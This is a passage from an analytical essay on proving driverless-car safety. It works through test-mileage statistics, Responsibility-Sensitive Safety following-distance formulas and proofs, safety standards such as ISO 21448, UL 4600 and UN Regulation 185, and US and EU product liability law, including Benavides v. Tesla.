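n = ln(0.05) / ln(R) ≈ −2.996 / −0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would take about 12.5 years.

A fleet with a fifth of the human death rate could still fail this test. It would average 0.6 deaths over 275 million miles, which gives it a 45% chance of at least one. Measuring the death rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate the rate to within 20%, researchers would need to observe (1.96 / 0.2)², or about 96, deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars.

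The figure of 275 million miles also depends on debatable choices. Carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for individual components, which would require only 64 million miles. Koopman and Widen use a more recent US rate of one death per 74 million miles, which lowers the requirement for 95% confidence to about 222 million. They also point out that the death rate on Pennsylvania's most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on its safest. A fleet that keeps to safe roads should have to beat a lower human death rate, and would need more miles to show that it does.

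Injuries are much easier to test for than deaths because they are much more common. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the same formula requires only about 3.9 million miles without an injury. The claim that road miles can't show safety is therefore right about deaths but mostly wrong about injuries.

### How far fleets have driven since

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009. Google's successor project, Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It was adding more than 4 million a week, according to *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026), so it must have passed 275 million in early July. Waymo has now driven the distance that seemed out of reach for a test fleet, although it drove most of those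 miles after its cars had gone into service.

The test also requires that nobody died, but Waymo's main safety statistics combine fatal and serious-injury crashes. They imply about three such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. If one of the three killed somebody, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles, or nearly 580 million with two deaths. A death counts regardless of fault, even if a speeding driver hit a stationary Waymo car.

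A larger problem is that the formula assumes the system and its use stay the same. The safety researcher Lorenzo Strigini notes this assumption, while defending Kalra and Paddock's inference, in an exchange that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Waymo has changed both the system and its use, with frequent software updates, new cities and, for a time, freeways.

Suppose a company releases new software every month and its cars drive 4 million miles a week. Each release covers about 17 million miles before the next one replaces it. A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers has an 83% chance of driving that far without a death, so a month without one is very weak evidence that the release is safe. Testing one release over 275 million miles would take 16 months.

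Researchers disagree about how much test miles driven on earlier software still count. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye argue in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) that testing has to start again if even one line of the planning code changes, because nobody can know whether the change introduced a new failure. Koopman and Widen say only that adding up miles across upgrades is problematic.

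Restarting the count of test miles from zero after every software change seems too strict, because a change to how the car parks hardly cancels the evidence about how it brakes on a main road. But engineers need some reason to believe that a change hasn't affected the car's other behaviour, and miles driven before the change can't provide one. Waymo's school-bus failures, for instance, followed a change to a different part of the software.

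Injury crashes allow a faster check on each release. Over 4 million miles, human drivers on Waymo's streets would have about 15 crashes with a reported injury, and Waymo's cars have about three. If an update made the cars drive no better than people, the company would probably notice within a week or two. By then, cars running the update would already be carrying passengers. The check would also miss a new tendency to enter closed freeway lanes, because that had injured nobody.

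### Simulators and staged tests

Companies can also test in simulation, run the car through a list of staged scenarios, or count how often a safety driver has to take over. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues criticise all three. A company can keep the number of takeovers low by testing on easy roads. Engineers can tune a car to pass the listed scenarios, but it may still fail on similar ones.

They also object that a simulator's accuracy with one planner doesn't show that it will be accurate with another. Suppose a simulator predicts one planner's crash rate almost perfectly. The company then installs a new planner that, once in 100 million hours, does something so odd that it confuses nearby drivers and causes a crash. The simulator may not model that confusion, because the old planner never caused it.

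This is a fair objection, but it also applies to rule-based planners, which confuse people too. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also overstate how far statistics fall short. They assume one death per million hours of human driving and ask for a thousandfold improvement, which would require 30 billion miles. At 30 mph, Kalra and Paddock's figure is about one death per three million hours, and Mobileye itself chose the thousandfold target. A better method would still be valuable, because even 275 million miles is far too many to drive before every release.

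### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The method they proposed, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into mathematics. It starts from five rules that most drivers would recognise: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't take the right of way when others haven't given it, be careful where you can't see far, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. The aim is that a car following these rules never causes a crash, though it can still be in one, for example if it is surrounded on a busy motorway and another car hits it.

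The rule against hitting anyone from behind becomes a minimum following distance. The worst case is that the car in front brakes as hard as it reasonably might, while the car behind speeds up until it reacts, and then brakes only moderately:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − w² / (2B)

- v is the speed of the car behind, and w is the speed of the car in front.
- ρ is the response time of the car behind.
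- a is the most it might accelerate during that time.
- b is the least it will brake afterwards.
- B is the most the front car might brake.

The first three terms add up to the distance the car behind needs to stop. The last term is the distance the front car covers while stopping. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², own braking of 4 m/s² and front-car braking of 8 m/s². Then

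d = 10 + 0.25 + 441/8 − 400/16 ≈ 40.4 metres

This is a gap of two seconds. If engineers assume that the car behind will always brake at 6 m/s² or more, the third term falls from 55.1 to 36.75 and the distance falls to 22 metres, or 1.1 seconds. With the same formula and traffic, the first setting leaves a gap that other drivers will cut into and the second makes the car follow quite closely, so the choice of parameters determines how assertive the car is.

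The safe distance also depends on how hard the front car is assumed to brake. If engineers assumed it could stop instantly, the car behind would have to stay 65 metres back, and traffic could not flow normally. If they assume too little braking, the guarantee fails. Suppose the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, and the car behind, 40.4 metres back, does only the minimum that the rule requires. It will hit the front car at about 6 m/s. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think regulators should set these values, because the values determine what one driver may assume about another.

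### Why engineers can prove something about it

The formula comes with a required response when the gap falls below d. During its response time, the car may accelerate at no more than a. It must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Once stopped, it may not set off until the gap is safe.

The proof takes one dangerous episode at a time. Just before an episode begins, the gap is safe. The calculation of d allows for the worst the front car may do, so the required response prevents a collision. The episode ends with a safe gap or a stationary car, and either way the next one starts from a safe gap. The same reasoning applies to every later episode, so the car never hits the one in front as long as the assumptions hold.

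Unlike test miles, this lets engineers check a single step and reuse the result instead of imagining every possible future. Computers can also check the proof. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) set out the model in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with physical motion, and proved that cars following one another don't collide. It also converted the model into program code by steps that preserve the proof, so the guarantee covers the code as well as the equations.

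Such a proof can also remain valid after a software update. The model doesn't depend on how engineers build the planner, so a new release keeps the guarantee if it still obeys the rule. This is the best argument for constrained behaviour, because it addresses the problem that frequent releases create for evidence based on mileage.

But writing a rule down doesn't always make it checkable. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) observes that Mobileye expressed its model in equations of motion without putting the rules themselves into formal logic, so nobody could derive what the rules implied together. The paper supplies a logic for doing this. It also treats the line between assertive and aggressive driving as a social one, which a proof cannot determine.

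### What the proof takes for granted

The formula uses the distance to the car in front and the speeds of both cars. Whatever kind of planner the car has, these values come from perception software trained to interpret sensor data. If the software misses an object, the car can hit it even when the planner follows its rules. Koopman and his team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones.

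Mobileye proposes having at least two independent subsystems detect every object. If each subsystem makes a dangerous mistake in one hour out of about 32,000, and the mistakes are unrelated, both will fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. Engineers can test each subsystem on recordings instead of driving for a billion hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that this requires around 100,000 hours of data.

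The weak point is the assumption that the mistakes are unrelated. Heavy spray can affect cameras and lidar at the same time, and two learned systems may both fail on an object that neither saw in training. If 1% of one subsystem's mistakes coincide with the other's, the joint failure rate is about 300 times the target. Engineers would then have to show how rarely the mistakes coincide, which again requires looking for very rare events.

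Perception also affects the parameters. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow different braking values for wet or icy roads, but the car has to detect which kind of road it is on. Koopman notes that oil or sand can make even a dry road slippery, and that such cases are probably too rare to appear in the training data. If the car in the example can brake at only 2 m/s² on an oily patch, it needs a gap of about 95 metres to be safe behind a car that still has good grip, but it will leave only 40 metres if it classifies the road as normal.

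### Cases that the rules leave out

A car can also meet its specification while doing something dangerous that the specification doesn't mention. A Waymo car that drove between cones into a closed freeway lane could have kept the required distance from every vehicle and worker. Cruise's robotaxi dragged a woman while carrying out a manoeuvre its engineers had specified in advance. Checking either car against its rules would have found these problems only if somebody had thought to write a rule about them.

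Koopman and Widen warn that totals can hide this kind of omission too. They imagine driverless cars that cut pedestrian deaths by 90%, with every remaining death caused by a car rolling through a stop sign. Testing against an explicit rule would easily catch that failure, which average crash rates would miss. Such tests are best at finding violations of rules that somebody has already written.

Rules can also conflict, and Mobileye had to design its model to avoid this. For each nearby vehicle, the car calculates the most it may accelerate, and then it obeys the lowest of these limits. These limits can't conflict, because a car that obeys the lowest obeys them all. A conflict could arise if the model also required a car to speed up slightly when somebody approaches too fast from behind. That sensible-looking rule would set a minimum acceleration, which might be higher than the maximum calculated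 for the car in front. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give this rule as an example of a small change that would break both the calculation and the proof.

The proof is therefore easy partly because the model leaves out some of what a good driver does. A company that wants more capable behaviour has to add rules, and each addition may require a new proof. Rule-based planners therefore lose some of their advantage in testing as they handle more situations.

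### A car that only its engineers can predict

Testing a car against its rules shows whether it does what its engineers expect. Surden and Williams (2016), in *Technological Opacity, Predictability, and Self-Driving Cars*, argue that a car may be predictable to its engineers and still puzzle the pedestrians around it. Until recently, people controlled the machines that moved freely, such as cars, and computers controlled machines with little freedom of movement, such as lifts. A driverless car is controlled by a computer and moves freely, a combination that is new to the people who share space with it.

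Pedestrians often avoid harm by guessing what drivers intend. Someone stepping off a kerb assumes the driver can see roughly what they can, wants to get somewhere and doesn't want to hit anyone. A car that follows its distance rule may stop when the gap to another vehicle drops slightly below 40.4 metres, and a pedestrian on the pavement can't tell why. They may think it has stopped for them and start to cross just as the gap reopens and the car moves off.

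Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They want their rules to produce agile driving, and they warn that very defensive cars will confuse human drivers. But their proof doesn't measure confusion. A company has to test for it with people, for example by pausing a video of the car and asking pedestrians what it will do next. A rule-based car has no obvious advantage in this test.

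### Putting a checker on a learned planner

The proof applies to any car that obeys the distance rule, so a company can benefit from it without writing the whole planner by hand. It can add a small checker to a learned planner, as some hybrid planners already do. This checker calculates the minimum distance to each nearby vehicle, and if a proposed trajectory would bring the car closer than that to any of them, it applies the required braking instead.

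Engineers then have to verify a short program instead of a network with millions of internal values. The limit on the network's behaviour stays in place however often they retrain it. The idea is older than driverless cars. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of Mobileye's model, cites the Simplex architecture, in which a simple controller that engineers trust takes over when a complex one approaches the edge of safe operation. It also cites later designs for cars, including one intended to account for uncertain perception.

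This reply is convincing. The testability argument therefore supports explicit limits on what a car may do, but gives little reason to prefer a rule-based planner inside those limits. Even a simple checker can achieve a lot, as the collision check in Mosaic did, though it did not prevent every at-fault collision.

Like any other set of rules, a checker can't react to an object that perception missed. It also can't identify a closed lane or a police officer in the road unless somebody gave it a rule and the information to apply it. Its sudden braking can contribute to a crash if the following driver can't see the reason for it, even though that driver would be responsible under Mobileye's model.

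The stalled truck shows what a checker can and can't do. For two vehicles heading towards each other, the model requires enough room for both to react and stop, and it expects harder braking from the one on the wrong side of the road. Suppose the driverless car is passing the truck at 5 m/s and an oncoming car approaches at 15 m/s. Keep the earlier response time and acceleration, and let the driverless car brake at 4 m/s² and the oncoming car at 3 m/s². The minimum distance is then

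7.75 + 42.7 + 2.75 + 4.5 ≈ 58 metres

A checker can use this figure to stop a learned planner from pulling out too late, but the check never requires the car to pull out. Waiting behind the truck satisfies the distance rule for as long as the truck stays there, so a car that never improvises passes the check.

### What the standards require

The older engineering standards deal mainly with faults. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electronic systems, covers broken hardware and software bugs. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues pointed out that a car with no faults can still crash because it makes a bad decision.

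ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with this second kind of danger. It covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the situation, and hazards from foreseeable misuse. The standard divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the maker knows about them. The maker has to reduce the risk in known hazardous scenarios, search for unknown ones, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. A complete set of rules for known situations would therefore meet only part of the standard.

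UL 4600, an American standard that first appeared in 2020 and that Koopman helped to write, requires a safety case. This is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the stalled truck, part of it might look like this:

- **Claim:** the car passes stationary vehicles without an unreasonable risk of a head-on collision.
- **Argument:** it enters the oncoming lane only when the gap exceeds the minimum distance, and its sensors can see well beyond that distance.
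- **Evidence:** sensor tests in rain and darkness, simulated passes, a proof that the checker works, and records of close calls on the road.

UL 4600 lists many hazards for the maker to consider, but it doesn't set a number of test miles or prescribe a type of planner. An explicit rule makes the safety argument easier to write, because the maker can point to it, but evidence about the sensors is just as hard to collect with either kind of planner.

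The United Nations has taken a similar approach. In June 2026 its vehicle-standards forum adopted rules for automated driving in two versions. The binding version, draft UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. The other is a template that countries such as the US may adopt or ignore. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July that Regulation No. 185 would take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them objected. It was therefore not yet in force in early December, and a UN official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expects it to be in January 2027.

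*UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (Inside Global Tech, 2026) explains that, under both versions, a maker has to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The maker needs a safety case, an audited safety management system, and evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads. After release, it has to monitor its cars and report serious events. According to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, the rules rely more on these elements than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

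The UN rules do not openly favour written driving rules, and Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, calls their approach technology-neutral. But they do require cars to comply with traffic law, and compliance is easier to document if the planner or a checker contains the law in explicit form. In the draft guidance that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, however, compliance with road rules is only one of four ways to judge whether testing has covered enough. The others are the driving environment, the car's skills and the types of scenario, and under the guidance none of the four is sufficient alone.

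Other parts of the UN rules require more than caution. The car must not disrupt traffic unreasonably, so a maker would have trouble defending one that waits behind a broken-down truck for hours. The car must also have a way to detect and follow instructions from police and other road-safety officials. The draft guidance lets the maker meet this requirement through remote staff, or by allowing the official to drive the car, so the car doesn't have to improvise.

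The US had no federal safety rule specific to automated driving in force when Inside Global Tech described the drafts in May 2026. NHTSA began updating its voluntary guidance in July and is taking comments until July 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the possible chapters include safety cases, work zones and dealing with emergency responders. Until the agency goes further, American companies largely decide for themselves how much evidence they need before releasing a new software version.

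## How product liability law judges driving software

If a driverless car injures somebody despite its maker's testing, a court may have to decide whether the design was good enough. US courts do this mainly under product liability law, which varies by state. The injured person often doesn't have to show that anyone at the company was careless. In *Michael v. FCA US LLC* (2023, available on CounselStack), a federal court in Arizona explained that strict liability depends on the quality of the product, not the defendant's conduct.

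### Three kinds of defect

A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its design, like a robotaxi that leaves the factory with a loose lidar. It has a design defect if the design itself is unsafe, so every unit shares the problem. A maker can also be liable for failure to warn if it didn't tell people about a danger they needed to know.

Most complaints about driving software concern its design, because every car in a fleet runs the same code. *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Florida case about a fatal 2019 crash, is typical. The judge dismissed the manufacturing claim because the plaintiffs had no evidence that the car departed from Tesla's intended design, according to the defence law firm WSHB.

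A written rule can blur the distinction between manufacturing and design defects. Suppose engineers specify that the car may pass a stalled truck only if the oncoming lane is clear for 80 metres, and a programmer types 8. An injured person could argue that the car has a manufacturing defect because it departed from the maker's own specification, which would avoid any argument about costs and benefits. A court might still call it a design defect, since every car has the same typo. A learned planner gets its behaviour from training, so if it pulls out too early, there is seldom such a precise specification that it has departed from.

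Warnings matter to buyers and passengers but are little use to an oncoming cyclist, who hasn't seen them.

Strict product liability traditionally applies to businesses that sell or distribute products. A robotaxi company that builds its own driving system and sells only rides could argue that strict liability doesn't apply because it never sold anyone a car. An injured person could still sue the company, as the operator, for negligence. The examples below assume that the court applies product liability law.

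### Two tests for a design

Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the jury weighs the design's risks against its benefits. Florida lets plaintiffs use either test, as WSHB explains. For the risk-utility test, many states also require the plaintiff to show a reasonable alternative design, meaning a safer, practicable one that the maker could have used. California's rule is more favorable to plaintiffs, because once they show that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

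The consumer-expectation test may not be available for unusual events, though it sounds easier for an injured person to meet. In *Harcourt v. Tesla*, which Notice Registry summarises, a toddler climbed into a new Model X and started it, and the car hit the child's mother. The mother had given up the risk-utility argument and relied only on consumer expectations. She lost because a California appeal court held that ordinary consumers couldn't have formed expectations about how such a complex car would behave in that situation.

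The same reasoning could block many claims about improvisation, because they mostly arise from unusual situations. A lawyer can avoid this by describing the event more generally. Few people know what a driverless car should do behind a stalled truck, but nearly everyone expects it not to drive into a cyclist. Much of the argument in court would be about which description is right.

### The car crosses the line and hits a cyclist

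Suppose the driverless car waits thirty seconds behind the truck, crosses the solid line and hits an oncoming cyclist. The cyclist has to prove an injury, a defect, and a causal link between them. If the judge allows the consumer-expectation test, the cyclist has a good case. Otherwise, the cyclist has to identify a better design.

One candidate is to have a remote assistant confirm that the lane is clear before every pass. The following figures are invented. The fleet passes 100,000 stationary vehicles a year, with five injury crashes per million passes. Confirmation would cut that to one per million, and the average injury costs $1 million. The alternative design would then save

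100,000 × (5 − 1) / 1,000,000 × $1 million = $400,000 a year

If each confirmation costs $2 in staff time, and the extra delay to everyone on the street costs $80,000 a year, the alternative costs $280,000 a year. A jury that accepted these numbers should find that the maker ought to have adopted the alternative. At $4 a confirmation, the alternative would cost $480,000 a year, and the maker should win.

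The alternative may also cause new crashes. If the longer wait leads to one rear-end injury per million passes, the net saving falls to $300,000, barely more than the cost. Courts rarely get figures this clear, and each side's experts would dispute all of them.

The cyclist must also show that the alternative would have prevented this crash. If low sun hid the cyclist from the car's cameras, the assistant watching the same video might have approved the pass too. The maker can argue that the cyclist was partly at fault, for example by riding without lights at dusk. In most states, such fault reduces the award.

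### The car waits and is hit from behind

Suppose the driverless car stays behind the truck, and a driver looking at a phone hits the car from behind and injures a passenger in it. The passenger has an easy claim against that driver, who should have been watching the road. A claim against the car's maker is much harder, because the passenger has to show that waiting was a defect.

Timing makes this harder still. If the crash comes ten seconds after the car stops, a good human driver might also still have been there, so improvising might not have prevented it. After ten minutes the manufacturer can no longer use that defence, but the stationary car has been visible for so long that the other driver's inattention looks worse.

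In the waiting case, the passenger also has to show that going round would have been safer overall, including for people in the oncoming lane. The passenger may do better to argue that the car should have switched on its hazard lights or called remote assistance sooner. Both are cheap, and neither requires the car to improvise or drive on the wrong side of the road.

Even if the passenger wins, the maker may owe only a share of the damages. If the injury costs $300,000 and the jury assigns 20% of the fault to the car's design, the maker pays $60,000 in states where each defendant covers only its own share. In some other states, the passenger could collect the whole amount from the maker.

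People who lose an hour stuck behind a driverless car usually can't recover damages, because courts seldom award them for delay without injury or property damage.

### Finding a better design in rules or in a network

A written rule gives the injured person something specific to challenge. Before trial, the cyclist's lawyers can demand the car's rule for passing, find that it required only 60 metres of clear road, and propose 90. An expert can change the number, rerun the car's recorded data and see whether the car would have waited. The change costs almost nothing to program. If emails show that an engineer once suggested 90 metres and a manager refused because the cars would wait too long, they will probably become the main evidence at trial.

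The same rule can help the maker, which can explain why it chose 60 metres, show thousands of simulated passes, and perhaps prove that 90 metres would have made the cars block streets and cause other crashes. A ranked rulebook like the one Censi and colleagues proposed would let a jury see whether the maker put people's safety above keeping traffic moving.

A learned planner may have no number to change. The cyclist's expert could propose more training examples of oncoming bicycles, or a larger penalty for collisions, but would have to retrain the network to find out what either change does. Few injured people can pay for that, and the retrained network might avoid this cyclist and hit somebody else. But a reward function is written down, and a jury would not like one that made passing worthwhile at a 2.8% risk of collision, as the invented scoring in the earlier example did.

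The most practical alternative design for a learned planner is usually a rule-based limit on it. A checker that prevents the car from crossing a lane line without a minimum clear distance needs little code, is cheap to build and is already familiar in the industry. A cyclist who sues can argue that a reasonable maker would have added one, without having to challenge the network itself. This argument isn't available if the maker already had a checker and it failed, or if the perception system didn't detect the cyclist.

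Federal courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later software fix to prove that the earlier design was defective. They may allow it as evidence that a safer design was feasible, if the maker disputes that. California courts are more willing to admit this evidence in strict liability cases.

If the injured person can't identify the fault, some courts will infer a defect from an accident that ordinarily happens only when a product is defective. A court could readily draw that inference if a car swerved into a parked van on an empty street, but less readily if the car misjudged a pass, because competent drivers misjudge passes too.

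### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-known verdict on driving software concerns driver assistance, in which a person must supervise the car. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (Insurance Journal, 2026) and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

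Judge Beth Bloom decided in June 2025 which claims the jury could hear. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, one theory she allowed was that Tesla had designed Autopilot so that drivers could switch it on outside its operational design domain, such as on the two-lane street where the crash happened. Her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) for the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida also addressed an expert's criticisms of the driver-monitoring system, the triggering of collision warnings and automatic braking, and Tesla's failure to warn and train customers.

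In August 2025 the jury assigned Tesla 33% of the fault. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* lists the award as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages. The punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, were 4.7 times the rest of the award against Tesla. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer.

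Tesla asked Judge Bloom to throw out the verdict or order a new trial, arguing among other things that references to Elon Musk's statements about Autopilot had misled the jury (Electrek, 2026). Bloom refused in February 2026. Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending in August.

The appeal bears on what counts as an alternative design. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) announces a brief, filed on 9 July, that opposes any duty to adopt safety features that aren't standard in the industry. If the court agrees broadly, plaintiffs would find it harder to rely on an experimental planner or an unusual checker. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed their own brief the same day. According to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, they want the verdict struck down or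 the punitive damages cut to three times the compensatory damages. If the court applied that limit to the $42.6 million Tesla owes in compensation, the total would fall from $243 million to about $170 million.

The verdict is weak evidence of how a jury would treat a car that improvises. McGee was supposed to be driving, and much of the dispute was about whether Tesla's design encouraged inattention. That argument doesn't apply to a robotaxi with no driver. But the jury held a maker partly liable for a crash even though the driver had behaved very badly, so the texting driver in the waiting case might not bear all the blame. The argument about the operational design domain also matters to makers of driverless cars, because a company that sends its cars onto roads they can't handle has no inattentive driver to share the fault with.

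### Claims over driverless cars

Several of the best-known legal claims over automated cars ended in settlements, which set no precedent. Cruise settled with the woman its robotaxi dragged in 2023, reportedly for between $8 million and $12 million. General Motors also settled a 2018 lawsuit by Oscar Nilsson over a collision in San Francisco between his motorcycle and a Cruise test car with a safety driver aboard. Nilsson said the car started to change lanes, then moved back into his path.

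Waymo also faces injury claims. A cyclist sued it in 2025 after a passenger getting out of one of its cars in San Francisco opened the door into the cyclist's path. A claim like this may depend more on where the car stopped than on how it drove.

Nilsson's complaint was unusual because it alleged that the car drove negligently, as a person might, instead of alleging a design defect. Legal scholars disagree about whether courts should judge driverless cars this way, one act at a time, or by the design's record across the fleet.

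### Judging the fleet

In 2017 Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, proposed that when a driverless car crashes while working properly, courts should judge its software by the overall performance of the fleet. Human drivers each make their own decisions, but one operating system in effect drives every car in a fleet. Under his proposal, the maker has met its duty to design the software reasonably safely if testing before release shows that the fleet is at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles, whatever happened in the individual crash.

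The maker would also have to warn consumers that some risk remains. Geistfeld would let the maker meet this duty by disclosing the annual insurance premium, which insurers would set using the same fleet data. This form of warning suits car buyers better than robotaxi passengers.

The best argument for this standard is that a single crash is weak evidence of whether a design is good. Any planner will occasionally hit somebody, whether it passes stalled trucks or waits behind them. A jury that hears from an injured cyclist will tend to favour the change that would have prevented that injury, even if the same change might injure two other people elsewhere, whereas fleet data include all three injuries. Makers would also know before release what they had to achieve in every state that accepted the standard. Geistfeld argues that widely shared state law already supports the standard and that two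 federal regulations could make it uniform.

But the standard is hard to apply before release. Halving the death rate that a fleet must beat doubles the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated, to about 550 million miles without a death. The distance without a reported injury also doubles, to just under 8 million miles, which a very safe test fleet could manage. So the standard is workable if courts accept injury data in place of deaths. Courts would also have to decide whether a major software update requires new evidence.

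The greater harm is to people injured by faults that were easy to fix. A fleet could be five times as safe as human drivers and still keep entering closed freeway lanes. If one of its cars killed a worker there, the maker could cite the fleet's average safety record in its defense, even if engineers had known about the fault for months.

Geistfeld's proposal contains a partial answer. Makers would stay strictly liable for malfunctions, including those caused by programming errors, and the fleet standard would protect only cars that were working as designed. But this leaves open what counts as an error. In Waymo's school-bus failures, each instruction worked roughly as its engineers had written it, but the combined result was plainly a mistake. With a learned planner, the parties could argue for years about whether an odd decision was a malfunction or the network's ordinary behaviour.

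### Judging the single act

In *Winning the Imitation Game*, Widen and Koopman (2023) propose that legislatures create a legal category called the "computer driver". An injured person could then claim that the computer driver had driven negligently, and the manufacturer would pay if the claim succeeded. The test, which Koopman and Widen (2023) set out in *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, is whether the car took at least as much care as an attentive, unimpaired human would have in similar circumstances.

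In the cyclist's case, the jury would decide whether a careful person would have pulled out at that moment. It can do so from the car's video and a map of the street, without anyone having to propose a better neural network. The passenger in the waiting case would usually lose, because a careful person might well have stayed behind the truck for a while. The passenger might win if the car had waited for half an hour on a busy street.

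The great advantage of the negligence standard is that courts have judged driving by it for a century, and the idea itself is older. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) quotes the classic English definition of 1856, which compares a person's conduct with what a reasonable and prudent person would have done. It also argues that anyone who uses a machine in place of a person can reasonably expect the same level of safety. The mental aspects of negligence, such as inattention, are hard to apply to software, but Kingston (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability*, cites a standard handbook of US tort law for the view that negligence depends only on conduct and doesn't require a careless state of mind.

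Negligence claims are probably also cheaper for everyone. Kingston reports an argument that US settlements over product design are typically almost ten times as large as those over human negligence, not counting the cost of any recall. The figure is second-hand and isn't broken down by type of injury, so it shows at most that design cases are expensive.

Human drivers get no credit for a good record, so someone who has driven safely for thirty years still has to pay after running a red light. Defenders of the fleet standard could object that Widen and Koopman would punish a company for rare lapses by a car that saves lives, but that would treat the company as the law already treats human drivers.

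Liability need not ruin the maker of a safe fleet. In the earlier illustration, human drivers would have had 800 injury crashes over a distance in which robotaxis had 160. Suppose carelessness caused 500 of the human crashes, and a careful human would have avoided 60 of the robotaxis' crashes. The maker would pay for 60 crashes, whereas human drivers and their insurers would have paid for 500. If the fleet met Geistfeld's standard, the maker might not have to pay for any of those 60 on the basis of a design defect.

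The two standards also use different human drivers as benchmarks. Geistfeld compares the fleet with conventional vehicles as people actually drive them, including when drunk or exhausted, while Koopman and Widen use a driver who is sober and paying attention. A fleet that is twice as safe as the average human driver could be only slightly safer than a sober, attentive one.

Comparing a car with a careful human driver works well only where people broadly agree on what a careful driver would do, and they don't agree about passing on a solid line. Juries in two similar cases could reach opposite verdicts, and engineers can't program a car to satisfy both. The standard is also too low for a car that can detect more than a person can. If lidar could have detected a cyclist in the dark whom a careful human could not have seen, a car that hit the cyclist might have met the standard, even though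 a better-designed car would have stopped. An ordinary design-defect claim could cover such cases if legislatures kept both kinds of claim available.

In their later paper on net risk, Koopman and Widen treat lower overall risk and the avoidance of negligent driving as separate requirements, and think a car should meet both. This seems more sensible than relying on either one alone when deciding whether to release a car. But it doesn't settle who pays when a very safe fleet makes a careless mistake, and on that question they disagree with Geistfeld.

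### The new European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces its 1985 product liability rules. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, the date as corrected by the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853*. Article 4 defines software as a product and counts a company that develops a product for its own use as a manufacturer. A robotaxi company would therefore struggle to argue that it had only sold rides.

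Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This is close to the consumer-expectation test, but the expectations are those of the public at large, including cyclists. The injured person doesn't have to show carelessness, and the article doesn't mention a reasonable alternative design.

| Article | Rule | Behind the stalled truck |
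|---|---|---|
| 9(1) | The maker must disclose relevant evidence once a claim is plausible | The cyclist can ask for the car's logs and its conditions for passing |
| 10(2)(b) | The court presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm | This may help the cyclist if such a requirement covers crossing the line |
| 10(4) | The court presumes a defect, causation or both if proof is excessively difficult and the claimant shows they are likely | This may help the cyclist if a network made the decision |
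| 11(1)(d) | The maker isn't liable if obeying legal requirements caused the defect | This may excuse waiting, but only if the law really forbade passing |
| 13(1) | A third party's conduct doesn't reduce the maker's liability to the injured person | The texting driver's fault doesn't reduce what the maker owes the passenger |

The maker can rebut any of the presumptions. If it pays the passenger in full, it can try to recover part of the money from the texting driver under national law. The passenger still has to establish a defect, which is as hard in the waiting case as in the US.

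The recitals, which explain a directive's purpose and guide courts without binding them, address learning machines more explicitly. Recital 32 of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes a manufacturer liable for harm if it "designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour". The recital explains Article 7(2)(c), which concerns a product's ability to keep learning or gain new features after release, so it doesn't cover every learned planner. A network that engineers freeze before release doesn't learn on the road, however unexpected its decisions may be.

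Liability doesn't depend on fault, so a maker is no better off when its written rules interact unexpectedly than when its neural network behaves unexpectedly. Recital 32 mainly stops a maker from escaping liability by saying that the machine taught itself.

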